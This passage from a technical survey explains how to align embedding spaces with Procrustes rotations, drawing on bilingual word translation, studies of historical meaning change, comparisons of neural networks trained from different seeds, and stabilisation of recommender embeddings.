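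On the same English–Italian data, their rotation translated 36.9% of the words correctly. Much of the remaining error came from hubs, which are words that lie close to many others in a high-dimensional space and are therefore returned as the translation of many different words. Smith and colleagues corrected for hubs by estimating how likely each candidate was to translate back to the original word, which raised the score to 41.7%. Dropping the least useful directions raised it to 43.1%. Neither gain came from a better rotation, so a low matching score can result from the method used to search for neighbours, even when the alignment is as good as it can be.

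Their most relevant experiment replaced the dictionary with unreliable anchors. They paired all 47,074 strings that occur in both vocabularies, assuming that a string such as "London" or "DNA" means much the same in English and Italian. Many of these pairs are wrong or involve rare words. The free map's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 1.0%, while their full method still reached 39.9%. The comparison slightly favours the full method, which also corrects for hubs. But a related method that standardises both spaces and then rotates them, without that correction, scored 29.1%. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from constraining the map, since a rotation has less freedom to fit wrong pairs.

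### Finding anchors without a dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used no known translation pairs. They trained a small network, the discriminator, to distinguish mapped English vectors from vectors of the other language, while training the map to make the two harder to distinguish. After each step, a correction moved the map closer to an orthogonal matrix. Once this had produced a rough alignment, they took frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages as anchors and computed the Procrustes rotation from them. To compare words, they used a similarity score that penalises hubs by subtracting each word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

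The table gives the share of correct first choices for 1,500 English words, with 200,000 candidates in each language. All three columns use the score that penalises hubs.

| From English into | Procrustes with a 5,000-word dictionary | No dictionary, before Procrustes | No dictionary, after Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 77.8% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
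| Russian | 51.7% | 37.2% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 23.4% | 32.5% |
| Esperanto | 29.3% | 18.6% | 28.2% |

For the three large western European languages, anchors that the method found by itself worked as well as anchors from a dictionary. This is strong evidence that the spaces have similar shapes, because the first stage used only their shapes. Anyone comparing two versions of a model can skip this stage, since running the same input through both versions gives correct pairs.

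### When two spaces differ in shape

The lower rows of the table suggest that a rotation fits distant languages less well, but they don't prove it, because translating single words between English and Chinese is also a less well-defined task. The Esperanto embeddings were also trained on far less text. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) tests more directly whether two embedding spaces have the same shape. It builds a graph for each language by linking each word to its nearest neighbour. If one space were a rotated copy of the other, the two graphs would be identical once each word was replaced by its translation. In ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, the graphs matched only once. Even the ten most frequent English words and their German translations had different graphs.

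A single changed link makes this test fail, yet two spaces can be nearly rotated copies of each other and still disagree about which of two near neighbours is nearer. The same work therefore introduces a graded measure called eigenvector similarity. To compute it, one builds the neighbour graph for each language and writes it as a matrix called the Laplacian, which has the number of each word's links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two words are linked. One then takes enough of the largest eigenvalues to make up 90% of the sum of all the eigenvalues, and adds up the squared differences between the two languages' lists. Despite its name, the measure is zero for graphs with the same eigenvalues and grows as they diverge. It needs no dictionary, because relabelling the points of a graph doesn't change its eigenvalues.

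*A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) applies this measure to the 10,000 most frequent words of each language and finds that it drops considerably when the embeddings are reduced to fewer dimensions. Two languages may therefore agree on the main directions but differ in the finer ones. Some of the drop may also occur with any embeddings, since neighbour graphs can differ less when the points lie in few dimensions.

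The experiment closest to retraining a model is in the appendix of the paper by Conneau and colleagues, who aligned English embeddings with other English embeddings. This removes differences between languages, and each word should match itself. Embeddings trained on the same text aligned perfectly when only the seed differed, and aligned well when the algorithm differed, given the correction for hubs. When one embedding was trained on Wikipedia and the other on Gigaword, a large archive of news reports, accuracy fell, mostly for rarer words. It fell further when the algorithm differed too. The training text mattered just as much between languages. With a dictionary and a Procrustes fit, English–Italian accuracy was 44.9% for embeddings trained on a mixed collection of web text and 63.7% for embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The newer training algorithm accounted for only about two points of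 the 18.8-point gain. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the gain to similar patterns of word co-occurrence in the two Wikipedias.

The amount of training text also matters. When Mikolov and colleagues translated English words ranked 15,000th to 19,000th by frequency, the correct Spanish word was among the first five choices about 60% of the time with the large news corpora, but only 25% of the time with the smaller ones. A rare word appears in few training examples, so its position in each embedding is partly random, and a rotation cannot align the random parts.

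In the English–English test, "aligned perfectly" means that each word's nearest candidate was its own counterpart, even if the two were far apart. For example, two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are 0.89 apart, yet they match if every other candidate has a similarity below 0.6. The result therefore shows that a rotation relates retrained word embeddings well enough to identify every word, but not that the remaining distances are small. A search for unintended changes depends on those distances.

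### Leftover distance as change of meaning

Hamilton and colleagues used six collections of English, French, German and Chinese text, the longest covering 1800 to 1999. They trained 300-dimensional embeddings for each decade and aligned them with those of the next decade. They treated any distance that remained between a word's two vectors as a change in its meaning.

Hamilton and colleagues checked the results in two ways. The first used 28 documented shifts, such as "broadcast" moving away from "seed" and towards "radio". Word2vec embeddings got the direction of every shift right on Google's collection of books, and 87.5% of them on a cleaner but much smaller collection. This check measures similarities between pairs of words within each decade, which a rotation can't change, so it isn't evidence for the alignment, though people often cite it as such. The second check, which did use the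 rotation, took the ten words with the largest distance left after alignment between the 1900s and the 1990s in English fiction and looked each one up in dictionaries and historical texts. Seven of the ten words on the word2vec list had really changed meaning, including "wanting", which went from "lacking" to "wishing". For embeddings built by factorising a table of word counts, the figure was four in ten.

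Among the false discoveries, "romance" and "special" ranked high because some of the digitised books included advertisements on their covers. "Male" kept its meaning but began to appear in discussions of gender equality. On the full collection of books, scientific terms dominated the list because later decades contained more scientific writing, so Hamilton and colleagues used fiction instead. In all these cases, the vectors moved because the surrounding words had changed, even though the meaning had not. The distance left after alignment reflects any change in how the data use a word, so somebody still has to find out what kind of change it is.

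Ten words can't show how many real changes the method missed. The SemEval-2020 competition provided a broader test, with words in several languages that human annotators had judged as changed or unchanged. According to Gruppi and colleagues, the best systems classified about 70% of them correctly. Performance also depends heavily on the amount of text. *Dynamics of Meaning* cites an experiment in which cutting the SemEval text collections to about 150,000 words each reduced the performance of three detection methods, including one based on Procrustes, by 67% on average.

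*Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) describes the predominant approach as aligning two spaces and ranking words by cosine distance. It proposes comparing each word's nearest neighbours in the two spaces instead. This requires no rotation, because the neighbours are found within each space separately. Reading the two lists of neighbours side by side also helps to explain a change.

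*AETAS* (Wang, 2025), a study of the records of London's Old Bailey criminal court, used both methods. Between the 1750s and the 1900s, the neighbours of "justice" changed from words such as "magistrate" to judges' surnames such as "Bigham", because the later records frequently refer to judges by title, as in "Mr Justice Bigham". But with five neighbours per word, seven of the eight words that shifted most kept none of their neighbours, so overlap couldn't rank those seven. Cosine distances after alignment ranged from 0.39 to 0.57 for the same eight words.

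### Apparent change where nothing changed

Even if no word changed meaning between two decades, the distances left after alignment wouldn't be zero, because each embedding is trained on a different sample of text and from a different random start. This noise is largest for rare words. Hamilton and colleagues reported that frequent words change more slowly, but conceded that sampling noise alone would produce this pattern in their count-based embeddings. They used word2vec for that analysis, starting each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors.

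A direct remedy is to measure the distance between aligned embeddings when word meanings cannot have changed. Wang randomly split the records of a period into two halves, trained an embedding on each, aligned the two, and measured the distance between each word's two vectors. Over 20 repetitions, the average distance was between 0.06 and 0.09, depending on the period. "Justice" moved by 0.565 between the 1750s and the 1850s, against its baseline of 0.066, which leaves a net change of about 0.50. All seven words that Wang examined in detail moved at least three times as far as their baselines.

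A second control was much less reassuring. Wang shuffled the time labels and measured how often the shuffled data produced a change at least as large as the real one. This happened at least 18% of the time for every word and period, and "justice" was only 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the shuffled results. The failure would be more worrying if the shuffling moved individual trials than if it moved whole decades, because data with shuffled decades would still contain real historical change, making the test very hard to pass. Wang treats the test as a conservative sanity check and does not claim statistical significance.

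The split-half baseline seems to miss changes that affect all words. In Wang's results, "poverty" moved by 0.26 between the 1750s and the 1900s, which is near the median for the 500 most frequent words and about four times the noise. The court's business and its style of reporting probably changed, which affects every word a little, since it seems unlikely that half of the common words in these records changed their meaning that much. Two halves of the same decade share a style, so comparing them can't reveal this effect.

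The measured change also depends on how training starts. Besides training each period from scratch, Wang trained a series of smaller embeddings in which each period continued from the one before. Between the 1750s and the 1850s, "justice" shifted by 0.57 with separate training and 0.40 with continued training. "Transportation", the old punishment of shipping convicts overseas, shifted by 0.53 with separate training and 0.14 with continued training. It occurs 2,283 times in the 1750s records and 62 times in the 1850s records. With so few occurrences, continued training leaves its vector close to the old position even though the word's use has changed. Other differences between the two set-ups, such as the number of coordinates, may have contributed. Fine-tuning a language model is also continued training, so the distance on inputs unlike the new training data may be small partly because that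 data contained little that would move their representations.

Training noise is the easiest kind to reduce. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) trained 80 embeddings for each period, aligned them with one another, averaged each word's position, and then aligned the averages across periods. If the runs' errors are independent, averaging 80 of them reduces the noise about ninefold. Averaging does not reduce noise from the text itself, since all 80 runs use the same text.

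Without such a control, a threshold can flag words as changed even when their meanings have not changed. *Dynamics of Meaning* flags a word if its similarity between two centuries is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average for that pair of centuries. In a normal distribution, 21% of values fall below that threshold, whatever the mean and standard deviation. The study flagged between 16% and 22% of words under all six combinations of embedding and alignment method, and it presents this consistency as a sign that the threshold is stable. But two samples from the same century would have produced about the same share of flagged words.

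### How researchers choose anchors

Most studies of change over time use every word that both periods share as an anchor, and rely on the unchanged majority to outweigh the words that changed. Wang did this with roughly 6,600 to 10,400 shared words, depending on the periods. To test how much the choice of anchors mattered, Wang then refitted the rotation using only the 1,000 frequent words that had moved least in the first alignment. The two alignments' rankings of words by change had a rank correlation of 0.83.

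This is mildly reassuring, but the ranking had only 19 entries, from seven words over three pairs of periods with two gaps. The selection was also circular, as Wang acknowledges, because the first alignment decided which words counted as stable. Any systematic error in it would tend to recur in the second. Other choices affected the ranking as much or more. Aligning each period with the next, instead of aligning them all with the 1900s, gave a correlation of 0.88 with the original ranking. The amount of text had a larger effect than the choice of anchors. Cutting the later records down to the size of the 1750s sample gave a correlation of only 0.57 for the change from the 1750s to the 1850s.

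*Dynamics of Meaning*, the Sinhala study, used as anchors the 210 words that occurred in all six centuries. Including a seventh century, whose records are sparse, would have left only 80. The researchers therefore chose anchors for their availability and had no separate evidence that their meanings were stable. They also searched for change among the same 210 words. One example is *ræs*, whose neighbours had to do with gathering in the 14th century and with the Buddha's radiance in the 15th. As an anchor, *ræs* had also helped to determine the rotation.

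The small number of anchors caused a second problem. The study compared word2vec embeddings with 50 coordinates and FastText embeddings with 300, and preferred FastText partly because its leftover distance was smaller. Its average squared remainder over the 210 unit-length anchors was 57.6, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.86 after alignment. For word2vec, the remainder was 174.2 and the similarity 0.59. But 210 anchors can't determine a rotation in 300 dimensions. Random-matrix theory gives a rough idea of how well the fit would do by chance. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors, spread evenly over d coordinates with n no larger than d, the best rotation produces an average cosine similarity of about

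1 − n/(4d).

With 210 anchors and 300 coordinates, the chance level is 0.825. With 50 coordinates, there are more anchors than coordinates, so a different formula applies and the chance level is about 0.40. These levels are only approximate because real word vectors aren't spread evenly. Relative to chance, the word2vec alignment was the stronger of the two. Testing both alignments on a few dozen held-out anchors would have shown which was better.

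### The same checks for model versions

The split-half test can be adapted as a no-change control for a fine-tuned model. An evaluator splits the fine-tuning data randomly in half, fine-tunes a copy of the old version on each half with a different seed, and measures the Procrustes distance between the two copies. Both copies contain the intended change, so this distance estimates the noise from the data and the seed. The Old Bailey figures suggest that it leaves out the small shifts that any further training would cause. To estimate those shifts, the evaluator can fine-tune a third copy on neutral text for the same number of steps and compare it with the old version.

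Before seeing any distances, researchers should choose anchors that they have reason to believe are stable. The fit needs several times as many anchors as coordinates, because with 4,096 of each, even unrelated random activations would have an average similarity of 0.75 after alignment. Repeating the fit with a second, independently chosen list of anchors would show how much the ranking of changed inputs depends on the choice of anchors. Ranking thousands of prompts would make this a much stronger test than one with 19 entries.

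Comparing the distances between all pairs of anchors in one version with the same distances in the other shows whether the two versions have the same shape, before any fitting. Eigenvalues are unnecessary because it is known which anchors correspond. If the distances differ widely, no rotation can fit well, and the Procrustes fit will spread the mismatch over all the anchors. The total distance after fitting is then still a fair measure of how much the versions differ, but the distance for any single prompt is weak evidence of whether that prompt's representation changed.

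## Networks retrained from different starting weights

When two sets of word embeddings differ only in their random seed, a rotation matches each word's vector in one set to the same word's vector in the other. Deep networks are harder to match because they compute activations in many layers, and different parts of a network allow different changes of coordinates.

### Which changes of coordinates leave the outputs alone

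A transformer's residual stream can turn freely, as mentioned earlier, if the matrices around it turn too. To see why, write its value at one position in the text as a row vector h. Each layer normalises h before using it. The simplest method, RMSNorm, divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates. Call the result N(h). A rotation doesn't change the length of h, so N(hQ) = N(h)Q. Now multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by Q, and put Qᵀ in front of every matrix W that takes input from it. The layer then computes

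N(hQ)·QᵀW = N(h)·QQᵀW = N(h)W,

exactly as before. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on this result. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked it on a model with 200 million parameters. Its loss was about 3.02, and a random rotation of all its matrices changed that by much less than a new seed would.

The result depends on how the model normalises, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) works through the cases. Most models multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain. This scaling doesn't generally commute with rotation, so one first has to fold the gains into the next matrix. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). Because a rotation can change that direction, one has to build the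 subtraction into the matrices that add to the residual stream. Some models normalise a layer's output just before adding it to the stream. No later matrix can then absorb those gains, so rotating the stream changes what the model computes.

Every layer has to use the same rotation Q, because the residual stream carries each layer's output forward to all the later ones. Using a different rotation at each layer would require an extra matrix between layers. So if two networks trained from different seeds were rotated copies of each other, the rotation fitted at the first layer would also align the last. Fitting a new rotation at every layer tests the weaker claim that each layer matches its counterpart under some rotation.

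Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort the other parts of a transformer by which changes to their weights leave the output the same. A smooth nonlinear function such as GELU acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons can only be reordered. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses its query and key matrices only through their product, and likewise its value and output matrices. One can therefore insert any invertible map, followed by its inverse, between the two matrices of either pair without changing their product.

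| Part of the network | Changes that leave the outputs alone |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, with the gains folded in | Any rotation, the same at every layer |
| Neurons with GELU | Reordering |
| Neurons with ReLU | Reordering, and rescaling by positive numbers |
| Inside an attention head | Any invertible linear map |
| Whole attention heads | Reordering |

Inside an attention head, a Procrustes fit is therefore too strict. Most of the experiments below apply it to the residual stream.

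### Preferred axes in trained models

Kornblith and colleagues' argument that training favours no orientation holds for plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, whose steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (2, 1), Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it points along (1, 1), ignoring sign. If the coordinates are rotated so that the whole gradient lies along the first axis, Adam's first step follows the gradient exactly, again ignoring sign, which is the direction (0.89, 0.45) in the original coordinates.

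Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under gradient descent, each pair stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%. Singh did not rotate the residual stream, but Adam's updates depend on its basis in the same way. Two rotated copies of a network therefore may not remain rotated copies when trained with Adam.

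The axes of the residual stream show signs of this. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. If no axis were special, large features would spread over all the coordinates. After a random rotation, the extremes disappeared and the kurtosis of the activations, a measure of heavy tails, was almost exactly 3, the value for a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors, which left Adam as the most likely cause. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) added evidence for this with an optimiser that computes Adam's running averages in rotated coordinates, which almost eliminated the extreme values.

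In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 627 sentences through 12 language models. For each coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate of another model, then measured the correlation on the rest. It averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. For two seeds of Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.30, with a similar drop after rotation. A fitted rotation did far better than matching single coordinates, with or without the random rotation. Between Pythia seeds, the average gap grew from 0.003 at the start of training to 0.014 after 143,000 steps, with most of the increase after step 30,000.

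The coordinates of networks trained from different seeds correspond slightly better than chance, but far too weakly for reordering alone to align them. de Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and sometimes the last, because in most models these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others, which inflated the scores. Such tokens can also distort a Procrustes fit, because a few very large activations can largely determine the rotation.

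### McCann's test with sparse autoencoders

McCann tested whether an interpretability tool built for a network trained from one seed works on a network trained from another. The tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few recurring directions, called features. Its encoder determines how strongly each feature is present, or "fires", and its decoder adds up those directions accordingly. The score is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

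The first test used a transformer with two layers, 64 coordinates in its residual stream and 104,448 parameters. It processed strings of three kinds of brackets, and at each position it output the current token, the nesting depth and whether the string was still valid. McCann trained five seeds independently and another five that shared frozen input and output weights. The second test used nine public seeds of Pythia-70m, a model with six layers and 512 coordinates. In both tests, McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one network unchanged to another network's activations, then applied it again after a Procrustes fit. McCann also used the same test to compare checkpoints within a training run.

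| Networks compared | Explained variance without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket models, independent seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Bracket model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 |
| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | −0.86 | 0.73 |

The ranges cover different places in the network. Without a rotation, an autoencoder from another Pythia seed did worse than guessing the average at every place from the third layer's output onwards. The rotation corrected most of this. McCann reports no test on held-out anchors, but 65,536 token positions are plenty for fitting a rotation in 512 dimensions, so overfitting probably contributed little. The last row covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer. An autoencoder there explained 0.907 of the variance on the checkpoint it was trained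 on, so a rotation closed most of the gap but left a noticeable part.

High explained variance doesn't show that a rotation has matched individual inputs. On the bracket models, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, because the autoencoder reconstructs almost anything that varies along the same directions and by the same amounts as the real activations. A rotation could therefore restore the score by aligning the main directions of the two sets of activations, even if the two activations for each input didn't end up close together. Fitting a rotation to these main directions alone, without pairing activations by input, would show how much of the recovery depends on the pairing.

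Feature firing is a stricter test because it compares the networks input by input. McCann ran both networks' activations through the same autoencoder and measured how well each feature's firing strength correlated between the two. Averaged over features and pairs of Pythia seeds, the correlation ranged across layers from 0.01 to 0.08 without a rotation and from 0.25 to 0.44 with one. After rotation, between 15% and 51% of the features had a correlation above 0.5. Correlations for the bracket models reached 0.27 to 0.74, while two measurements on the same network had a correlation of 0.96 or more. A rotation recovers a substantial part of the correspondence between seeds, but on Pythia most features still fire quite differently.

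The weights also differed between seeds after alignment. For the bracket models with shared input and output weights, McCann searched for the best combination of a stream rotation, rotations within heads, and reorderings of heads and neurons. The largest average squared difference in any weight matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30, against a target of 0.001 set in advance. McCann also replaced individual components, such as attention heads, with their average output and recorded how much the loss rose. Across 10 components, these effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between seeds, although the networks' outputs were nearly identical in three of four pairs, so networks can produce nearly the same outputs while relying on their components to different degrees.

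One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the proposal that a random rotation separates the seeds' coordinates. McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation should separate the features too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would average only about 0.16. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many of their directions hardly moved during training. McCann's conclusion that matching decoders don't prove matching features seems right, but it doesn't explain why the decoders match.

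### Is the rotation between seeds random?

McCann goes further and describes the rotation between seeds as uniformly random. The average distance from the identity given earlier, 31.99, is almost exactly what chance predicts, and the eigenvalues are spread around the unit circle like those of a random rotation. But both tests give all 512 directions equal weight, and the fit is arbitrary in directions that the activations hardly use (see the section on the mathematics). Those directions would look random however the networks were related.

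In McCann's comparison of two checkpoints of a bracket model, the rotation fitted at the input lay 10.4 from the identity, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation in 64 dimensions. But the old autoencoder still explained at least 90% of the variance there without any rotation, so the activations can't have turned much. The distance is probably large because the activations use few directions. The model has nine meaningful tokens and six coordinates for position, so its input activations vary in at most about 15 directions. A fit that left those 15 in place and turned the other 49 at random would lie √(2 × 49) ≈ 9.9 from the identity, near the measured value. McCann interprets the large distance as drift, but most of it may come from directions that the network doesn't use.

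Unused directions can't fully explain the Pythia seed results. If two seeds had even 20 directions in common, the distance would fall to √(2 × 492) ≈ 31.4, well outside the observed range, so the seeds clearly don't share coordinates. It is less clear whether the rotation is uniformly random. McCann describes the activations before the first layer as extremely low-rank, meaning that they lie in few directions, yet the rotations fitted there pass the same randomness tests as the rest. The reported p-value of about 1.000 for the eigenvalues also adds little evidence of randomness, because the test assumes independent values. The eigenvalues of a rotation tend to be more evenly spaced than independent values, which raises the p-value.

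The two tests also can't distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering of the coordinates. A random reordering leaves one coordinate in place on average, which puts it 31.97 from the identity. Its eigenvalues are also spread almost evenly. Only the distance to the nearest reordering separates the two cases. McCann measured 29.6, so the map is not a reordering. But by a rough calculation, a random rotation in 512 dimensions should be at least 29.8 from every reordering. The fitted rotations may be slightly closer to reorderings than random rotations are, as we would expect from the weak preferred axes. If the search also allowed sign changes, the minimum drops to about 29.6 and this evidence mostly disappears.

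One could fit the rotation twice, on separate halves of the text, and keep only the directions that both fits map to nearly the same place. Running the randomness tests on those directions alone would show whether the part of the rotation that the data determine is random. To check the method, one could compare a network with a slightly noisy copy of itself. The rotation should then be the identity on the directions kept, even where the full fit looks random. Using only these directions would also make the size of the rotation a better measure of drift between checkpoints.

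### How much each kind of map recovers

McCann fitted only rotations, so the experiments can't show whether another kind of map would do better. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of map on pairs of independently trained networks. It measured the average distance that remained between matching activations, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two inputs. The reordering could also flip signs, and the rotation included a shift and a single scale factor. A free linear map improves on reordering, and the last column below gives the share of that improvement that the rotation already achieves.

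| Pair of networks | Reordering | Rotation | Free linear map | Rotation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 78% |
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 85% |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 55% |

For the language and image models, a free linear map, which can also stretch and shear, fit only slightly better than a rotation. Nelson and colleagues measured all the errors on the data used for the fit, which favours the free map because it has the most parameters, so the true gap may be even smaller. The exception was the masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. For these models, the free map had only a third of the rotation's error.

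The errors are also larger than they appear. If two typical Pythia inputs are a third as far apart as the two most distant ones, an error of 0.150 is almost half the typical distance. An error that large would make a small unintended change between retrained versions hard to see.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to find the right axes without using matching pairs, by applying independent component analysis to each network separately. This method looks for directions along which the activations vary independently. It achieved 25% of the rotation's improvement over reordering on Pythia and 59% on the masked autoencoders. Separately trained networks therefore share some axes that can be found from the activations alone, though these needn't be the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

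Their theory gives a reason to expect a rotation that doesn't depend on how training starts. Suppose two networks produce the same outputs, and the layers after the one of interest stretch or shrink distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. Then the activations at that layer agree up to a rotation and a shift, with an error of at most a constant times

√(2L + L²).

If the later layers preserve distances exactly, the error is zero, but it grows quickly with distortion. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for one of 10%. Nelson and colleagues varied how closely the decoder preserved distances in small autoencoders for handwritten digits, and the mismatch between seeds shrank as L fell. L is hard to measure in a large network, and real training runs don't end with identical outputs, so the theorem explains why a rotation is plausible but doesn't guarantee a close fit.

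Work on image models supports the ranking. In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues joined the first layers of one convolutional network to the last layers of another with a single linear layer and a shift. The combined network kept much of its accuracy, which showed that a simple map was enough, at least for the task. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared reorderings, rotations and linear maps across dozens of image models. Linear maps aligned the networks only marginally better than rotations, while reorderings did worse but still beat chance. Networks trained from different seeds were most similar in the early layers and less so in deeper ones. Most of the similarity developed during the first pass through the training data, well before the networks became accurate. Good alignment may therefore reflect the data and the architecture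 more than the solution the networks finally learn.

Theus and colleagues tested whether an alignment also works for the weights. They aligned pairs of independently trained GPT-2 models, using one rotation for the whole residual stream and separate reorderings for neurons and heads, and then interpolated between their weights. Interpolating between unaligned networks usually produces models with a high loss, but after alignment, some of the paths had little or no increase in loss. This is good evidence that a single rotation can serve all layers. But one version of their method trains the alignment on the task, so a Procrustes fit to activations may not find a good rotation even when one exists.

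### Many models and many autoencoders

With more than two networks, one can rotate them all towards a common average instead of fitting each pair. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, start from the average of all the activation matrices, fit each model to it with a Procrustes rotation, recompute the average, and repeat until it stops changing. They tested the alignment on held-out anchors. For image models of different designs, an image's nearest match among 5,000 in another model was the same image 64% to 87% of the time, against 0.02% by chance, but the correlation between aligned coordinates was only 0.35 to 0.53. For language models, with 300 held-out inputs, the nearest match was correct 55% to 97% of the time and the correlation was 0.48 to 0.58.

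These models differ in size and architecture, so two seeds of one model should agree better. As with word embeddings, though, an aligned representation can be matched to the correct counterpart and still be far from it.

Saha and colleagues also scored each input by how closely the models agreed on it. Clear, typical images scored high and cluttered or ambiguous ones scored low, and largely the same images scored low in quite different groups of models. An unusual input's aligned representations may therefore be far apart after every retraining. Before treating that distance as a change, an evaluator needs to know how far the same input moves between models trained with the original procedure from several different seeds.

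The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its own random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of a GPT-2 model, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, though many reappeared in nearly all of them and some in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them did little damage to the reconstruction.

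The unstable features lay in much the same subspace in every run, although the autoencoders divided that subspace into different directions. If a new autoencoder is trained on each version of a model, many features will therefore seem to disappear even if the model hasn't changed, so comparing the subspaces is safer. This instability doesn't explain the low firing correlations between Pythia seeds, because McCann used the same autoencoder for both networks.

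### Equal scores with different generalisation

Two networks trained with different seeds may align well and score equally on a test, yet behave differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then asked whether, for example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, and accuracy on questions of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%. The copies all came from the same pretrained model, so they started in the same coordinates.

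McCoy and colleagues didn't measure Procrustes distances, but Kapoor and colleagues found a related pattern in activations when they used 17 altered sets of images to compare image models trained on ordinary photographs. The early layers aligned about as well as they did on the original photographs. The deeper layers diverged more as the images got further from the training data, and their alignment correlated with accuracy on the altered images. A comparison of retrained versions therefore needs held-out anchors from unfamiliar kinds of input, measured in the deeper layers, where different seeds already agree least.

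## Embedding models replaced in working search and recommendation systems

A search engine or recommender stores the vectors that its embedding model computed, sometimes for billions of documents, products or users. Retraining or replacing the model produces vectors in new coordinates. New queries then no longer match the stored documents, and a classifier trained on the old vectors gives meaningless results on the new ones. Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, give an example from their work at Netflix. If an application collects embeddings for 10 million users a day and retrains daily on the last three months of them, retraining the embedding model daily as well would mean recomputing about 900 million vectors every day. Rotating the new vectors into the old coordinates takes one small matrix multiplication per vector.

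### Recommenders retrained from scratch

Many recommenders give each user and each item a vector and score a pair by the dot product. As with the word and context tables of word2vec, multiplying the item table by any invertible matrix leaves the scores unchanged if the user table compensates. Zielnicki and Hsiao remove this freedom before fitting a rotation. If T holds the item vectors and W the user vectors, they decompose the table of scores as

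TWᵀ = USVᵀ,

and replace the item vectors with US^(1/2) and the user vectors with VS^(1/2). They then fit a Procrustes rotation to an earlier run, using only the items as anchors because they expect items to change less than users. The procedure preserves every user–item score, although the decomposition can change the distances among users and among items.

They tested this on a recommender trained on data from three dates.

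| Measure, compared with the first run | Two weeks later: before → after alignment | Four weeks later: before → after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, same user | 0.013 → 0.82 | 0.014 → 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity, same item | 0.042 → 0.82 | 0.095 → 0.82 |
| Agreement of rankings, new users with old items | 0.035 → 0.62 | 0.041 → 0.53 |

The aligned item embeddings were no further apart after four weeks than after two. A steady change in the items would have kept growing, so most of the remaining distance probably comes from retraining itself. The user embeddings did drift further, as expected if users' tastes changed. Comparing two training runs on the same data would have separated the effect of retraining from real changes in items and users.

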